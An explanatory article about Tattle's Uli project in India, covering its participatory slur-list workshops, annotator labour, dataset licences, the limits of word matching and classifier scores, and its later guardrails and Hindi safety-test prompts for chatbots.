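Some of the people the team invited to define abuse were reluctant to do it. Cheshta Arora describes the failed 2021 workshop where the team asked activists, academics and others to list slurs, hashtags and problematic posts. Forty minutes in, there were long silences, and the team ended the three-hour session half an hour early. The participants found the prospect of listing slurs overwhelming. One doubted that any list could be complete when there was "a universe of language", and another said that developing tools had become a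 fad. The participants also understood that software would struggle to tell a hostile slur from a casual or reclaimed one.

Arora attributes the failure partly to Zoom and to the team's inexperience as facilitators. She also thinks the participants expected the tool to solve every problem or none.

In later one-to-one conversations, people were clearer about what they wanted. The team showed them a board that ranked possible features by usefulness and ease of development. A feminist who built technology in India reversed the ranking. She advised the team to keep the filtering simple and add tools for archiving abuse, so that users would have a history of incidents for their complaints. The team answered that machine learning was a priority because Indian languages had so few resources, and because it had promised this to its funders. Arora concluded that people did not want a more complex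 tool.

The team's decision to switch off the machine-learning filter in 2023 supports that advice. The annotators had done a lot of unpleasant work to help train that filter. One of them gleefully congratulated the team on building a "perfect torture machine", and Arora agreed with the description. At about 40 posts an hour, annotators had to imagine the best, average and worst circumstances for each post, then forget them before the next.

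Her account is one insider's story, told in short literary scenes. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues offer more systematic evidence about Tattle's later work. The lead author followed the organisation for eight months in 2024, mostly online, and the study draws on 12 interviews with contributors and staff. It covers the slur list and a separate set of 2,000 Hindi prompts that Tattle made with 23 contributors to test the safety of chatbots. The study is a sympathetic account, since the lead author helped Tattle develop the Hindi project and the researchers showed Tattle a draft.

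By then Tattle had made the work less gruelling. Contributors to the Hindi project met in six 90-minute workshops, could speak instead of typing, and had access to counselling. Tattle paid them 1,200 rupees an hour, about ten times the usual rate for data work in India and almost four times what Uli's annotators could expect in 2022. Most of those interviewed were satisfied, but one past contributor, an author and policy consultant, had declined to join because they expected more. Tattle thought funders were unlikely to support such an expensive approach on a larger scale.

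Online abuse was not a priority for every contributor. Tattle's research lead recalled that some journalists had faced physical violence, and that one asked why the team was even trying to solve online abuse. These journalists had received plenty of it but had worse things to worry about, whereas the Coimbatore doubters may have seen too little to take it seriously.

Most contributors also thought dealing with platforms was outside their expertise and left those decisions to Tattle. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that better datasets may prevent some future harm but can't redress past harm while the people affected have no power to hold platforms to account. A platform can use the slur list and still ignore the people who wrote it. One contributor to the Hindi project challenged its licence terms and asked for more control over how the data would be governed. Tattle valued her criticism,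 but few others shared her interest.

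## How the data was released and used

Tattle published the slur list and the post dataset openly, so platforms can use them without asking permission. Arora and colleagues released the post dataset under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may copy, alter or sell the data as long as they credit the source and say what they changed. The slur list is under the Open Database License, according to Tattle's April 2025 introduction to the code. This licence also allows commercial use with credit, but anyone who publishes an altered version of the database must offer it on the same terms.

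If a company that runs a dating app adds 200 Marathi slurs to the list and publishes the longer version, other people may copy the new words too. If the company keeps the longer list on its own servers, it probably doesn't have to share anything. A company that mixes the post dataset into its training data never has to share the result.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2024), which certifies open projects that serve the public, lists Uli's licences in its registry as CC BY 4.0 and GPL-3.0 (a software licence) but omits the Open Database License. Tattle's own notice is the better guide because it specifically names the slur list. Tattle also advises readers on its website to check each dataset's licence.

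The post dataset is available on GitHub as CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open. Each tweet takes up three rows, one for each question the annotators answered. Each annotator has a column, labelled with a code instead of a name. A 1 means yes and a 0 means no. "NL" means that the annotator received the post but did not answer, and "NaN" means that the annotator never received it. Converting "NL" or "NaN" to 0 would wrongly count missing answers as judgments that a tweet is harmless.

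The team masked Twitter handles but left hashtags in. Vaidya and colleagues print a harmless example that greets the actress Jacqueline Fernandez by name. The files also contain the full text of each tweet, so someone could search for the wording and perhaps find who wrote it.

### Hiding words

The slur list is mainly used for word matching, which flags any text that contains a listed word, regardless of what the text means. George (2023), in *Meta Hidden Words and Uli*, admits that this may seem primitive in the era of AI, but defends it as transparent. Users can see which word caused a match, and anyone who can type can add to the list. Word matching also needs no training data, which is useful in languages that researchers and platforms have neglected.

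Some of the content creators and social media managers the team interviewed were already typing abusive words in Indian languages into Hidden Words, a Meta setting that hides comments containing words the user has chosen. When Meta made it easy to import lists of words, Tattle built a web page where people could pick their languages, copy the slurs and paste them into Instagram or Threads.

Hidden Words works in Instagram's phone app, whereas Tattle was still working on mobile access for Uli in March 2026. Unlike the plugin, it also protects a creator's followers, who don't see the hidden comments either. But the pasted list doesn't update, so a user who copied it in 2023 has none of the words added since unless she copied it again.

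Even with a current list, a program looking for exact matches misses a lot. If the list contained "witch", for example, the program would miss "w1tch". Tattle's code includes a notebook on both exact and approximate matching. Approximate matching generally allows small spelling differences, but a program that allowed one changed character would catch the harmless word "watch" as well as "w1tch".

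Coded language, such as the English sound-alikes that Prabhakar describes, is even harder to filter with a list, because adding a word would also hide every innocent use of it. George raises a similar problem with harmless words that later become abusive. At an October 2024 hackathon for Meta's Llama models, Tattle built a model to detect coded speech, but its brief note on the project gives no results.

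Word matching also hides slurs that people quote or condemn. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, studied this in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Roman letters. They generated 416 sentences, 144 of which contained a slur. Half of the 144 used the slur against a woman and half mentioned or condemned it, so the rule that any sentence with a slur is misogynistic was right exactly half the time. One pair of sentences meant "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong".

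The researchers built the test to produce that result and didn't test Uli's list, so it doesn't mean that half of Uli's matches are mistakes. On a real feed, a much larger share of slurs may be hostile. Some of the researchers' labels are also debatable. For example, they count "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic, though it could come from a friend reporting what happened.

The study shows that a longer list can't solve the problem, because both sentences in a pair contain the same word. Software that uses the surrounding words can do better. With the slurs masked, the best of five simple classifiers labelled both sentences correctly in about four out of five pairs. A leading large language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly, but it had already been exposed to the test's design, so that score is a best case.

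The harm from mistaking a quoted slur for abuse depends on how much the software hides. The plugin covers only the slur, so a reader can still understand "Calling a woman ▇▇▇ is wrong". Hidden Words hides the whole comment, so if a follower quotes the insult while defending a woman, that comment is hidden along with the abusive one.

### The filter for whole tweets

The machine-learning filter that the post dataset was meant to train ran for at most a year between the plugin's public launch and the team's decision to switch it off in July 2023. It is not known how many tweets the filter hid, or how many of those were harmless.

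Later descriptions make it seem to have lasted longer. Arora and colleagues' November 2023 paper still describes it as a feature of the plugin. In April 2024 the Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* credited Uli with hiding problematic posts, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's entry also mentions a machine-learning model. Tattle's *What is Uli* (March 2026) describes only a plugin that redacts abusive words.

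### Finding abuse on YouTube and Koo

People can also use the slur list to search for abuse. In the clearest outside example, Global Witness, a campaign group, and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, tested whether platforms act when users report hate speech. Tattle (2025) records in its activity log that the foundation used the slur list to find examples in English and Hindi, and the foundation's copy of the joint report links to Uli's website.

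For Global Witness' *Letting hate flourish*, researchers searched YouTube and Koo, an Indian platform similar to Twitter, for hate speech against women that clearly broke the platforms' rules. In November 2023, they reported 79 YouTube videos and 23 Koo posts through the platforms' ordinary reporting tools.

WIRED's *Hate Speech Proliferates on YouTube in India, Research Finds*, published in February 2024, reported that both platforms left hateful content up after the reports. YouTube told WIRED it was reviewing the content the magazine had sent, but did not say how long reviews take or whether it had already reviewed the reported videos. Koo said it had deleted 10 of the 23 posts and acted against the rest, for example by making them less visible or blacklisting an account. It had told Global Witness it typically doesn't delete posts that contain no explicit profanity and target no individual.

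A list suits this kind of work because researchers check the search results and can discard any in which someone is condemning a slur. The test doesn't show how accurate the list is, though, because the number of discarded results is unknown. The researchers may also have found some of the material in other ways. WIRED describes one video, with more than 760,000 views, claiming that a woman who stays quiet when a man hurts her in bed is showing extreme love for him, which can be said without a slur.

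There is much less evidence that platforms themselves use the list. The Mozilla Foundation stated in April 2024 that trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse at online companies, use the datasets behind the plugin to detect harmful content, but it named no company. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, whose entry relies on information from Tattle, claims only that the list is "publicly available for use" by such teams. Some companies may well have downloaded it, but there is no documented case of a platform using it to moderate posts.

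### Training classifiers on the tweets

Researchers have used the post dataset mainly to train and test classifiers. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are abusive) and recall (the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding abusive posts and one for finding harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are abusive, and a classifier flags 100 posts, of which only 60 are abusive. Its precision and recall are both 0.60, so its F1 for abuse is 0.60. Its F1 for harmless posts is 0.96, because it correctly labels 860 of the 900. The macro F1 is 0.78. A classifier that flagged nothing would label 90 per cent of posts correctly, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47.

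Arora and colleagues trained two language models on the posts that had a single annotator and tested them on the posts that had several, using the majority answer. IndicBERT had learned from general text in Indian languages, and XLM-T from tweets. The macro F1 scores were:

| Language | Question | IndicBERT | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Undirected | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| English | Directed | 0.38 | 0.70 |
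| English | Explicit language | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | Undirected | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | Directed | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | Explicit language | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Tamil | Undirected | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | Directed | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Tamil | Explicit language | 0.79 | 0.90 |

IndicBERT scored very poorly in English. If a third of the test posts were abusive, a program that labelled every post harmless would score 0.40, so IndicBERT seems to have learned almost nothing from the English tweets. Arora and colleagues think XLM-T did better because it had already been trained on tweets. Both models scored best in Tamil, where the annotators had agreed most, which makes sense because a model can't predict a label well if people apply it inconsistently.

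Nine teams registered for the competition, held in late 2023 at ICON, an Indian conference on language processing, but only two submitted results. Teams had three weeks to build a classifier for gendered abuse and four days to run it on new posts. The winners, mostly from the National Institute of Technology Silchar, scored 0.616 on the main task, and the other team scored 0.228.

The winning score isn't directly comparable with XLM-T's 0.70 to 0.85 on the two abuse questions, though it looks much worse. The competition combined all three languages into one score and used a different, though probably overlapping, set of test posts. Vaidya and colleagues also call their measure only "F-1", without saying whether it is macro F1. In the example above, the same classifier gets 0.60 on one measure and 0.78 on the other. It is also unclear which question the main task covered, because the organisers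 describe it as the directed question and the winners describe it as the undirected one. XLM-T was probably the better model, given its training on tweets, but the size of its advantage can't be worked out from these scores.

The winning team's model scored higher in the team's own tests. *"Breaking the Silence" Detecting and Mitigating Gendered Abuse* (Vetagiri, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) reports macro F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.79 for the main task on posts the team had held back from the training data. Most of those posts had a single annotator, whose other labels the model had probably seen in training, so it could score well by learning that annotator's habits. This would have helped less on the competition's test posts, which each had three annotators.

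On a second task, teams could add data from elsewhere. The winners added about 33,000 Hindi and 30,000 Tamil comments, along with a large English collection. Their score fell to 0.572, and they could not explain why. One likely reason is that the added Hindi and Tamil comments were labeled for abuse in general rather than gendered abuse. They outnumbered Uli's posts by about five to one, so the model mostly learned a different task. The team's paper also describes those comments as using 0 for abusive, the opposite of Uli's labels, and doesn't mention converting them. If the team didn't convert them, the model would have been trained on reversed labels.

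All these results are from 2023 and come from small models, so they give little idea of how well a current large language model would do on the same tweets.

### From the plugin to chatbots

Tattle later turned to AI systems, where the slur list has a new role as part of a guardrail, a check on what goes into or comes out of the system. Tattle's *Content Moderation API* documents an early version of a service that checks a text in three steps:

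1. If the text contains a word from the slur list, the service recommends blocking it.
2. If not, Llama Guard, a Meta language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, reads it. The service recommends blocking anything unsafe.
3. If the text passes both checks, the service compares it with a list of terms that the organisation has chosen for its own purposes. A match means that a person should review the text.

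Tattle's workshop slides, *AI Safety Guardrails*, place these checks between a user and a chatbot. If a message fails either of the first two checks, the user sees a request to enter a different question. The slides probably date from September 2025, when Tattle ran a guardrails workshop for non-profits working with Project Tech4Dev, which helps such organisations use technology.

According to the slides, word matching doesn't account for context, while machine-learning models do but are slower and more complex. Checking the list first saves time, but it also prevents the language model from correcting the list's mistakes. For example, if a woman wrote to a legal-advice chatbot, "My husband calls me [slur] in front of the children. Can I complain?", the service would block her message before it reached Llama Guard, which might have recognised it as a request for help.

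The notes that contributors wrote for each slur could reduce such mistakes. But the service reads the slurs from a plain text file and treats every match alike, so a mild word that friends use with each other has the same effect as the worst insult on the list. A developer could instead block only the most severe words and send the others to Llama Guard.

Tattle's advice to the non-profits led to further tools. Prabhakar (2025), in *Reflections on Building Safety Guardrails for Tech4Dev*, found that the non-profits worried as much about bland, unhelpful answers as about unsafe ones. Most published lists of AI risks suited them poorly because they were meant for companies that build the underlying models. An organisation that only uses a model can do little about the model's biases, but it can filter what users send. Prabhakar argues that chatbots in every field should ignore plainly abusive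 messages.

Tattle built three guardrails in December 2025 after studying chatbot data from two grassroots organisations. One detects slurs, another removes personal information and the third reduces assumptions about gender. Tattle presented them at a Tech4Dev meetup in February 2026 (Tattle, 2026). In its log, Tattle doesn't name the word list behind the slur detector, though Uli's seems the most likely one. It also doesn't report how often the detector blocks people who quote abuse when asking for help, which is important for a chatbot that advises women.

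Tattle made its 2,000 Hindi prompts, which cover hate speech and sex-related crimes, for MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The slur list can block a message before it reaches the chatbot, while the prompts test how the chatbot responds to messages that get through.
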